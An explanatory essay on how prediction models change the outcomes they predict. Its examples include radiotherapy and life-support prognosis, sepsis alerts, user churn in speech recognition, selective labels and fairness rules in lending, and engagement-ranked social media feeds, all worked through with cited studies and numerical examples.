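*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who survived a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and coin-tossing 0.5.

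*Calibration* is how closely predicted percentages match what happens. It is separate from discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model that halved every patient's true chance of an outcome would still rank patients correctly but be badly calibrated. Researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination.

### The wrong patients lose radiotherapy

Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the hospital to treat fewer people. The hospital reserves radiotherapy for those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in the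 example slow-growing ones do not respond at all.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each type, with these invented survival rates:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |
| Only patients with fast-growing tumours | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |

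When everyone gets treatment, 100 patients survive and 100 die, which makes 10,000 possible pairs of a survivor and a non-survivor. The model ranks 3,600 pairs correctly (60 survivors with slow-growing tumours times 60 deaths among the other patients) and 1,600 wrongly. The other 4,800 are ties, which each count as half, so the AUC is (3,600 + 2,400)/10,000, or 0.60. After the hospital adopts the model, 80 patients survive and 120 die. The model now ranks 4,800 of the 9,600 pairs correctly and ties on 4,000, so the AUC rises to about 0.71 even though 20 more patients have died.

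The policy in the last row follows the experts' advice equally well. It halves the amount of radiotherapy without causing any extra deaths, but its AUC is lower.

This example closely fits the strong version of the self-confirmation claim. Under the new policy, the hospital's recent records contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours. A doctor who wants to treat such patients again must argue for spending effort on a group in which only one in five survives. Anyone who compared the recent records with the older ones would see that twice as many used to survive.

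### When a higher AUC means harm

The theorem covers a model that sorts patients into two groups, where doctors treat only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome. It assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that the outcome is never certain in either group. Using the model therefore changes treatment for only one group. The AUC falls if treatment lowers the chance of the outcome in both groups, and stays the same or rises if treatment never lowers it. This holds whatever the model's initial AUC.

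Whether the change helped patients depends on what the model predicts and on what doctors did before:

| Predicted outcome and new policy | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival; treat those likely to survive | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival; treat those likely to survive | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack; treat those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
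| Heart attack; treat those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. Patients with a good forecast get the same care as before, so the gap between the groups can widen only if the other patients do worse. In the second row, patients with a good forecast gain a treatment, and a wider gap means the treatment helped them.

For heart attacks, the AUC is sure to rise only if treatment makes attacks more likely in both groups. This should be rare, because regulators usually require trials showing that a treatment works on average, though it could still harm a subgroup. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects and found harmful policies that raised the AUC even when the effects were moderate. In some cases it rose by more than 0.1.

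The theorem does not cover much of real medicine, where doctors have usually treated some patients and not others, and models combine many measurements. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend their table only for working out whether a model did harm after a hospital introduced it without a proper trial. They cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer as a real example of the kind of policy they have in mind. Doctors use the score to avoid overtreating patients with a poor forecast, but the paper does not show that this has harmed anyone.

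### Calibrated before and after

Checking calibration would reveal the change in the radiotherapy example, because the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% now survive. The second theorem generalises this. Suppose a model is calibrated on the old data and doctors treat only one of the two groups. The model stays calibrated only if, in each group, either the treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. This follows because a calibrated forecast equals the group's survival rate, so if the same forecast is calibrated before and after the change, the rate stayed the same. The rate changes by the change in treatment multiplied by the treatment's effect, so one of these must be zero.

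Van Amsterdam and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that a model which stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions. If the hospital used the model to withhold radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would stay at 60% and 40% and the forecasts would remain calibrated, but half of the patients would avoid the side effects without any loss of survival. The theorem shows that the predicted outcome has not changed, but other things that matter to patients may have.

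Poor calibration also tends to prompt retraining, which here would hide the damage. A model fitted to the new data would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance of survival. The hospital would keep withholding treatment, 20% of them would survive, and the model would be calibrated from then on, with an AUC of 0.71. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

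### Withdrawing life support

The best evidence from practice concerns people in a coma after cardiac arrest. Most of those who stay unconscious and die in intensive care die after doctors withdraw life support, often because the doctors expect severe brain damage. Suppose 100 patients have the same worrying test result, and 10 of them would recover with continued care. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, the records will show 100 deaths, and the test will seem to have been right every time. Most of these forecasts come from doctors interpreting tests, but an algorithm trained on the same records would learn the same error.

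For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 specialists to review 1,431 deaths at one American centre and estimate each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 64% of cases, at 5% or more in 31%, and at 10% or more in 14%. All the experts who reviewed a case put the chance at 1% or more in only 16% of cases.

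Most estimates were below 1%, so these figures do not mean that 64% of the patients would have recovered. The sample also includes 564 people who died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. On the other hand, the experts may have been too pessimistic, because they knew that the patients had died and had learned from hospitals where withdrawal is common. Elmer and colleagues tested for this by including 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. No expert put any of these patients' chances of recovery at 25% or less.

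Comparisons with places where doctors rarely withdraw life support do not rely on opinion. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest because they predicted a poor neurological outcome. They matched as many as they could with similar patients in South Korean and Italian studies where withdrawal was rare or absent. European guidelines from 2021 list signs of a poor outcome, such as absent reflexes and severely abnormal brain activity, and advise doctors to look for at least two.

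No patient with two or more of these signs made a good recovery in either setting. Between 15% and 25% of the matched Korean and Italian patients were alive after six months, all with severe disability. This is strong evidence that forecasts based on two signs are not merely self-fulfilling.

But when Lagebrant and colleagues matched patients regardless of how many signs they had, only one of 298 patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support recovered well, compared with 55 (18%) of their Korean matches. In the Italian comparison, none of 166 patients recovered well after withdrawal, compared with 43 (26%) of their matches. After adjusting for differences in risk, they estimate that 17–18% of the withdrawal group might have recovered well. This is a share of the whole group, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of patients with an uncertain forecast. If nobody with two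 signs would have recovered well, the estimate implies that nearly half of the remaining 194 or so patients might have.

That figure is probably the most uncertain in the study, because the Korean and Italian patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Across all matched patients, including those who never had life support withdrawn, 31–32% recovered well in both settings, which gives no sign of lost recoveries. But the withdrawal group made up only 18% of eligible patients in the two trials. Lost recoveries in 18% of that group would lower the overall recovery rate by only about 3 percentage points, and slightly better care elsewhere in the trials could hide a difference of that size.

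*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) is a German study of 101 patients who were still in a coma after three days and did not have life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A third had a good outcome a year later. Among the patients who later recovered, 5 of 29 lacked certain eye reflexes in the first week, and 2 of 19 had highly abnormal brain activity. By the end of the second week, only one recovering patient still had either sign.

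None of the 16 patients with two or more bad signs in the second week recovered well, but with so few patients, the true recovery rate could be as high as about 20%. The study left out 39 people whose doctors had withdrawn life support early. Their test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly with continued care, which suggests that these hospitals withdrew support from few people who would have recovered.

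The timing of decisions to withdraw life support therefore matters a great deal. Goetze and colleagues note that doctors make most of these decisions 3 to 10 days after cardiac arrest, when single signs of a poor outcome still give false alarms. An earlier study, as summarised by NEJM, estimated that delaying withdrawal could have saved 26% of patients, 16% with their brain function intact.

The evidence on brain injuries supports the same conclusion but is less precise. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* cites a study of severe injuries in which 70% of deaths followed the withdrawal of life support. Mass General Brigham's *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal* (2024) describes a study that drew on 1,392 patients at 18 American trauma centres and paired patients taken off life support with similar patients who stayed on it. More than 40% of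 the survivors in the second group regained at least some independence within six months. Because this figure covers only survivors, it does not show how many of the patients who died would have recovered.

Recovery can also take longer than most studies last. In a Pittsburgh study, more than a third of patients who were fully dependent three months after a severe brain injury were at least partly independent after two years, according to UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026). Doctors often withdraw life support within three days, but patients who recovered well often did not follow commands until nearly two weeks after the injury.

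None of these studies shows that withdrawing treatment is generally wrong. Continuing treatment leaves some survivors with severe disabilities, and some people would refuse it even with a fair chance of recovery. But patients and families can weigh those risks properly only if the forecast they hear is not based on deaths that resulted from acting on earlier forecasts.

### Warnings that look wrong because they work

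A good warning can turn out to be wrong because doctors act on it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone. If these work, fewer patients deteriorate than the model predicted, so the model appears to overestimate the risk.

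Suppose that without warnings, 100 patients have a 40% risk of deteriorating and another 900 have a 5% risk. The model is calibrated, with an AUC of 0.70, and 85 patients deteriorate. Doctors then start treating the high-risk group, and its risk falls to 20%. Now 65 patients deteriorate, but the AUC drops to 0.61 and the 40% forecast is twice the observed rate. If treatment cut the risk to 5%, the AUC would be 0.5, and the model would seem worthless even though it was preventing the most harm. This is the "benefit" case in the last row of the table of AUC changes. A hospital that dropped the model because of its poor score would lose the reduction in harm.

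Retraining may be no better. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* notes that researchers increasingly recommend regular updates because patients and treatments change. Updating the sepsis model would lower its forecast for the high-risk group from 40% to 20%. If doctors act only on risks above 30%, the warnings stop, the patients go untreated and their risk returns to 40%. The next update brings the warnings back. The hospital would treat these patients in some periods and not in others, even though each new model accurately fits the previous period's data.

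With a threshold of 15%, the warnings would continue and the forecast of 20% would stay correct, but only for patients who get the treatment. A new doctor who saw 20%, thought it acceptable and did nothing would leave the patient with a 40% risk.

### Testing the decision as well as the forecast

Checking a warning model only on untreated patients avoids outcomes altered by treatment, but it can raise false alarms about a sound model. Most untreated patients had low predicted risks, and doctors may have had good reason to think the others were safe. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that valid monitoring is still possible if analysts account for patients' characteristics and either doctors' treatment decisions depend only on recorded information or any bias in whom they treat stays constant over time. The method takes longer to detect a failing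 model when doctors trust the model too much, presumably because few high-risk patients then go untreated.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes another aim for monitoring, to limit how many patients a faulty model affects. An alert goes to a quality team that looks for the cause before deciding what to change. For the sepsis model, the team might find that the treatment was working, whereas automatic retraining would just lower the forecasts.

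This monitoring tests whether the forecasts are right. To find out whether using them helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which some randomly chosen doctors or other caregivers can use the model and the rest cannot. Researchers then compare average patient outcomes between the two groups. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model is less reliable, because other treatments and policies may have changed too. For models that trigger alerts, *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) adds that researchers should count the alerts. If two models could prevent the same number of bad outcomes, the one that prompts fewer interventions is preferable.

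Developers can also have a model predict the outcome under a stated treatment, which is called *prediction under intervention*. For a patient with a fast-growing tumour, such a model would give a 40% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it. For a patient with a slow-growing tumour, it would give 60% either way, so a doctor could see that radiotherapy would improve survival only for the first patient. Developers could not have estimated these figures from the hospital's original records, which contained no untreated patients. They need large randomised trials with detailed patient data, or records that include both treated and untreated patients and everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

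The US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency both call for monitoring after a model enters use, but when van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed their guidance in 2025, it focused more on predictive performance than on the effects of using the model. A hospital that followed such guidance and checked only the AUC would keep the radiotherapy policy and might well abandon the sepsis warnings.

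## Average accuracy when badly served people leave or are refused

A service's average accuracy can rise simply because the people it serves badly stop using it. Suppose a speech recogniser has 1,000 users. The 800 users in Group A have a common accent. The recogniser gets 10% of their words wrong, and 95% of them stay each month. The 200 users in Group B have a rarer accent. The recogniser gets 40% of their words wrong, and 70% of them stay each month. Nobody new joins, and the company never changes the recogniser.

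An engineer proposes an update that would cut group B's error rate from 40% to 20% but raise group A's from 10% to 12%.

| | At the start | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Users in group A | 800 | 588 |
| Users in group B | 200 | 24 |
| Group B's share | 20% | 3.8% |
| Average error | 16% | 11.2% |
| Average error with the update | 13.6% | 12.3% |

The update would have lowered the average error at the start. Six months later, it would raise the average error, because few of the people it helps are left. A manager relying on the current figures would therefore reject it. Counting departures would not reveal the problem, because more people left group A (212) than group B (176). The manager would have to compare departure rates (26% for group A and 88% for group B), which many online services can't do because they don't know which users belong to which group.

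### Retraining on the people who stay

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what happens when a company also retrains on its remaining users. For each group,

users next round = users now × ν(*R*) + new arrivals,

where *R* is the group's average loss and ν(*R*) is the share of users who stay, which falls as *R* rises. New arrivals stop a group from disappearing but may not restore its share. If 80 people joined group A and 20 joined group B every month, the speech recogniser would end up with 1,600 users in A and 67 in B, or 4%.

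Retraining adds a second effect, because a model fitted for the lowest average loss weights each group by its size. A shrinking group therefore gets worse service and shrinks further. This can happen even if the groups start out equal. In one of the paper's examples, a service chooses a single setting for everyone. Half of the users want −1, half want +1, and a user's loss is the squared distance from what they want. The setting with the lowest average loss is 0, where everyone has a loss of 1. The share who stay is *e*^(−loss), or 37%, and equal numbers join each group.

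Suppose that by chance the +1 group is 1% above its usual size and the −1 group is 1% below. Retraining moves the setting to 0.01, which lowers the larger group's loss to about 0.98 and raises the other's to 1.02. Because 37% of the extra users stay, 0.37 points of the 1% surplus remain, and the larger group's better retention adds 0.74 points. The imbalance therefore grows to 1.10% and keeps growing. The setting drifts towards +1, where the −1 group has a loss of 4 and only 2% of its members stay each round. Meanwhile, the average loss falls from 1 towards 0, so the company's metric improves even as the service gets worse for half of the people it was built for.

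Hashimoto and colleagues give a general condition for this instability. If *k* groups have equal sizes and losses, the balance between them is unstable when

ρ > *k*(1 − ν) / |ν′|.

Here ν is the share of users who stay at the balanced point, and ν′ is how fast that share changes with loss. The number ρ measures how strongly a change in the mix of users shifts losses from one group to another through retraining. It is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the groups' loss gradients and the curvature of the average loss. In the example, ρ is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4.

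Greater sensitivity to loss does not always worsen the imbalance between groups. If the share of users who stay each round were *e*^(−2 × loss), only 14% would stay at the balanced point. A 1% imbalance would then shrink to 0.68%, because most users would be new arrivals, who join both groups equally.

### A keyboard for two dialects

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the idea with a program that suggests the next word as people type. They trained versions of it on 366,361 tweets, varying the share of African-American English from 10% to 90%. They then paid 1,000 online workers to retype ten tweets each in either that dialect or standard American English. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the program.

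A live experiment over many rounds would have cost too much, so the researchers used these answers to simulate how many users would stay. With ordinary training, median satisfaction for African-American English was 3.7, and about 70% of users stayed. A training method designed to protect small groups raised these figures to 4.0 and 85%, while satisfaction and retention for standard English fell only slightly. If new users arrived at a steady rate, raising retention from 70% to 85% would double a group's eventual size.

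The survey is evidence that the choice of training method affects whether people want to stay. But the researchers assigned workers to a dialect regardless of how they spoke, and people who say they would leave may not do so. The workers' comments also suggested that they valued correct guesses at slang more than at common words, a preference the training loss did not reflect.

### Training for the worst-served group

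The protective method, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the highest average loss that any moderate reweighting of the data could produce, whereas ordinary training minimises average loss on the data as they are. If a group makes up a share α of users, and the method covers every reweighting within a chi-squared distance of (1/α − 1)², this highest loss is at least as high as the group's own loss. Reducing it therefore lowers the limit on how high the group's loss can be. The developer has to state the smallest group size to protect, but does not need to know who belongs to which group.

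In practice, the method ignores users whose loss is below a threshold and squares the excess for everyone else. Suppose 90 users want a setting of −1, ten want +1, and loss is now the plain distance from what a user wants. Ordinary training sets it to −1, so each user in the minority has a loss of 2 and the average is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.95, the robust method gives −0.04. This lowers the minority's loss to 1.04 but raises the majority's from 0 to 0.96, and the average rises to 0.97, nearly five times as high as before.

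This example is harsh because no setting suits both groups, whereas the keyboard's majority lost little. In either case, someone has to decide how much a small group's gain is worth. Hashimoto and colleagues appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who judged institutions by how the worst-off fare under them, and they acknowledge the objection that his standard is extremely risk-averse. They also warn that the method can treat corrupted data as a neglected minority. They consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans or university admissions, where the people it protects may not be those who have historically faced discrimination.

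*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that retraining can converge to a performatively stable model after some groups have vanished entirely. In another constructed example, group sizes stay fixed, but applicants alter their data to win approval and the accuracy gap between groups widens. The proofs show that such outcomes are possible but don't measure how common they are.

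Jin and colleagues add that common fairness methods can stop retraining from settling, and propose alternatives that they prove are stable and fair. One of their examples is weaker evidence against the robust method than it looks. The model in this example alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever, because each round gives more weight to the group that the previous model served worse. If the developer instead chose the weights and the new model together, as the robust method's definition requires, the model would go straight to 0 and stay there.

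### Loans that nobody made

A lender usually finds out when it has overestimated applicants, but not when it has underestimated people and refused them. Suppose a bank approves applicants it estimates are at least 80% likely to repay. It estimates 90% for one type of applicant when the true figure is 70%, and 70% for another type when the true figure is 90%. The bank soon discovers the first mistake, because more of those borrowers default than it expected. It doesn't discover the second, because it refuses those applicants and never learns that most would have repaid.

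Retraining can even make the bank more confident in a wrong refusal. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay. The bank's model has a single setting, zero or higher, that determines how strongly it favours one type of applicant. This type makes up 10% of applicants, and any setting above zero refuses the other 90%. The bank's records then contain only the favoured type, all of whom repaid, so retraining raises the setting to its maximum. If the bank could see everyone's outcomes, the best setting would be zero, and it would approve every applicant. Lending doesn't affect anyone's ability to repay in this example, so the missing outcomes alone cause the failure.

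Measuring fairness only among approved borrowers also leaves out the people who were refused. In simulated lending in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), algorithms designed to be fair behaved like one without a fairness goal, because they could not detect unfairness across the whole population.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose using approved borrowers to set upper and lower limits on the repayment rate of refused applicants, assuming that similar applicants repay at similar rates. The bank then trains its model for the worst case within those limits. In simulations with 100,000 applicants a round, this method came closer than its rivals to matching a model trained on everyone's outcomes. Pooling data from earlier rounds barely helped, because those rounds also lacked outcomes for refused applicants. Data on approved borrowers alone isn't enough to estimate how quickly repayment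 changes between similar applicants, so the researchers used a small set of applicants approved at random.

### When a fairness rule lowers credit scores

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) shows that requiring lenders to approve groups at equal rates can harm the group the rule is meant to protect, because a default damages the borrower as well as the bank. In the paper's simulations, repaying a loan raises a credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan expects to profit only if that chance is above 80%.

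Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 applicants:

| Applicants | Chance of repaying | Expected change in score if approved | Bank's expected profit per loan (a repaid loan earns 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 30 | 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 50 | 40% | −60 | −2 |

A bank interested only in profit approves the first 20 people, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. Approving the first 50 would raise the average by 12.75 points, but approving 80 would lower it by 5.25. Liu and colleagues call this relationship between the approval rate and the change in average score the *outcome curve*. If the bank approves 80% of a much larger group and has to equalise approval rates, it usually loses the least profit by approving about 80% of the small group too, which here lowers the small group's average score. The lower scores might then seem to justify refusing the group's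 members in future.

Liu and colleagues ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With the four-to-one ratio of losses to profits, requiring equal approval rates across groups lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but requiring equal approval rates only among people who would repay did not. With a ratio of ten to one, neither rule did harm, because the bank was too cautious to lend to people with such low scores. Neither rule is always safer, and the second can even make a bank approve fewer members of the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

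The case for fairness rules is stronger if the bank underestimates how many members of the group would repay. It then approves too few of them, so a rule that raises the number is more likely to help. This kind of error can persist because the bank doesn't see whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could instead maximise the group's expected score within a limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) offers a training method that keeps the probability of returning a model with unfair long-term effects below a chosen level. According to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), such methods estimate delayed effects by reweighting records of what happened after earlier decisions. As with patrol records, reweighting cannot supply outcomes that nobody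 observed.

### When neglecting fairness costs the bank too

Later effects can also favour a fairness rule. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, consider applicants at the bank's break-even point. If a default costs five times what a repaid loan earns, that point is a five-in-six chance of repaying, and lending to such a person earns nothing on average. Suppose those who repay return with a 90% chance of repaying again, while those who default return with lower scores and the bank refuses them at no further cost. The second loan then earns 0.4 of a repaid loan's profit on average, so approving the original applicant is worth a third of that profit, a gain the bank misses if it looks only at its present data.

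In simulations with the same credit data, the researchers varied how much weight a bank gave to reducing the refusal rate of the worse-off group, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Liu and colleagues' values for repayment and default, for every weight below about 0.19 there was a higher weight that was better for the bank, the worse-off group or both, and worse for neither. At 0.19, the minimum score for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, and the minimum for white applicants did not change. A rule that equalised refusal rates also made the bank refuse more white applicants, so the bank lost least by giving fairness no weight.

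These results are compatible with the harm Liu and colleagues found, because lending slightly below the break-even point can benefit everyone, while lending far below it mostly produces defaults. All these figures come from simulations in which researchers chose how scores respond to loans, so a bank would need to measure those responses before relying on either result.

Retraining and changes in behaviour can also make an initially fair model unfair. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite a finding by Mishler and Dalmasso that a model can be fair on its training data and become unfair after deployment. However, *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a mechanism that uses people's responses to incentives to give groups identical error rates, even if the groups start in very different circumstances. It does so by treating the groups differently, which some people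 would consider unfair in itself.

The choice of metric can also make harm to borrowers look like success. Suppose a bank scores itself on accuracy, counting a refusal as correct if the applicant would have defaulted. If it refuses a group of people who each have a 45% chance of repaying, it is wrong about 45% of them. If it lends to them instead, 55% default. Suppose the defaulters' chance of repaying a later loan then drops to 10%. Next time, the bank refuses the defaulters and is wrong about 10% of them. It lends again to those who repaid, whose chance is still 45%, and is wrong about 55% of them. Its overall error is now about 30%, compared with 45% when it refused everyone, but the group's average chance of repaying has fallen from 45% to about 26%.

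Valdrighi and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation where scores could only fall. As the bank lent to more Black applicants who were likely to default, its later accuracy improved and their ability to repay declined. The apparent improvement disappeared when the researchers judged the bank by the profits and losses on its loans.

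## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

A social media feed may change the people who use it, much as a loan can change a borrower's finances. Most feeds rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning how likely a user is to click, comment, share or keep watching. Suppose a feed starts showing more football, and one user's clicks on football double. She may be clicking because those posts are now at the top, she may have become a fan, or creators may have noticed that the feed is showing more football and begun making better clips. The company's records could look the same in each case, but some of these changes are harder to undo than others. If the feed dropped football, someone who had clicked out of convenience would stop at once, but a new fan would go looking for it, and creators might keep posting it for months.

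### Facebook's change of metric in 2018

The best-documented case of creators adapting to a feed began in January 2018. Mosseri (2018), the head of Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, especially between friends and family. He warned publishers and businesses that fewer people might see their posts, and said Facebook would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

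Facebook also had a commercial motive. People had been commenting, liking and sharing less during 2017, as Metz reported for CNN Business from internal documents. The company responded with a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the score according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

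Suppose 100 people see a cousin's holiday photos and 40 like them, which earns the post 40 points. Another 100 people see a post that insults a political party's supporters. Five like it and four write long comments, mostly to object. The insult earns 125 points before any multipliers, because each long comment adds 30 points whether it is friendly or hostile.

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list mocking things that white people say. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who attacked BuzzFeed or argued about race. BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals, meanwhile, struggled. He said his staff felt pressure to make bad content or see their posts do poorly.

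Political parties gave similar accounts. In an April 2019 report, Facebook's researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks drew the most engagement, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

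This is good evidence that creators noticed the incentive and believed they were following it, but weaker evidence of how much content changed overall. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018 and had an interest in blaming the ranking. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and campaigns turn negative for other reasons too. One research firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but its count began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the ranking changed.

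In tests in August 2018, the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, although they spent less time there. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Facebook had evidence against its metric within months, and its data scientists argued for changes. This episode does not fit the strong version of the self-confirmation claim, because people inside the company could see the case for a different ranking.

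The company's rule for approving changes was the larger obstacle. Part of the ranking boosted posts that seemed likely to attract comments and shares as they were repeatedly reshared. Early tests showed that weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other posts. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The company would thus judge the change by the same metric whose side effects the change was meant to reduce.

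In August 2021, after user surveys and public criticism, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. A vice-president said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

### Clicks that change while tastes stay the same

Recommendations can make people's behaviour more alike without altering what anyone enjoys. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with ten new items arriving every round. How much each user would enjoy each item never changes, and users know most of that value in advance. Every round, each user picks one new item, the one with the highest value of

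known enjoyment × (position in the list)^(−0.8).

An item in second place must appeal to a user about 1.7 times as much as the top item to get the click, and an item in tenth place about 6.3 times as much. Clicks that an item gets because of its position then enter the next round's data as if they were evidence of what users like.

The researchers measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. If each user has picked ten items and five are the same, the overlap is 5/15, or 33%. Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should like similar things. The researchers therefore compared the measured overlap with what the same users would have had under a perfect recommender, which ranked items by true enjoyment.

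When the service trained its recommender only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When it retrained every round, the excess similarity kept growing without a matching rise in enjoyment. This happened whether the recommender relied on popularity, item attributes, friends' choices or patterns in past behaviour. The users who missed out on the most enjoyment were generally those who had become most like their nearest neighbours.

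The loop also distorts comparisons between recommenders. Chaney and colleagues point out that a test on a live service's records favours recommenders similar to the one already in use, because users mostly chose from what it showed them. A recommender that suited users better could therefore score worse. This self-confirmation is fairly easy to correct because users' tastes can still be discovered. In a preliminary trial, weighting the records to account for the recommender's influence increased enjoyment and reduced the excess similarity.

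### Tastes that change too

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks will learn to make people more predictable, because it can then more reliably choose items they will click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. His claim requires that feeds can change people in this way, and whether an algorithm would learn to do so depends partly on how engineers train it.

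*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) analyses conditions in which recommender systems could create such loops. In its model, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the chance of a click is 1/(1 + *e*^(−μ)), which is 50% when interest is 0 and 95% when it is 3. Each time the service shows the item, interest rises by a small step if the user clicks and falls by the same step if not.

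A user whose interest is 1 clicks 73% of the time, so with a step of 0.1, their interest rises by about 0.05 on average. A user whose interest is −1 clicks 27% of the time, so their interest falls by the same amount. Mild likes and dislikes therefore tend to grow stronger, which also makes the user's clicks easier to predict. For a click with probability *p*, the best possible forecast has an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% but about 0.05 at 95% or 5%.

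Jiang and colleagues simulated services that showed a user five items at a time for 5,000 rounds. A service that knew the user's interests exactly, and always showed the current favourites, drove those interests to extremes faster than services that had to learn from clicks. A service that chose items at random did so most slowly. In this model, better predictions therefore speed up the move to extremes. They suggest adding new items continually, so that the service does not have to show any one item too often.

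The model builds in the main assumption behind Russell's claim, that seeing something you like makes you like it more. Under that assumption, even random recommendations eventually lead to extremes. But in about half of the simulated items, the step (the change in interest after each click) is negative, so the user gets bored. Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item goes to an extreme, but with a negative step it tends to return towards zero. Real feeds presumably contain both kinds of item, and a simulation cannot establish which is more common.

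### What users say they want

Engagement may be a poor guide to what people want even if their tastes never change. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person and the ten latest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants rated every post without knowing which list it came from, and said whether they wanted to see others like it.

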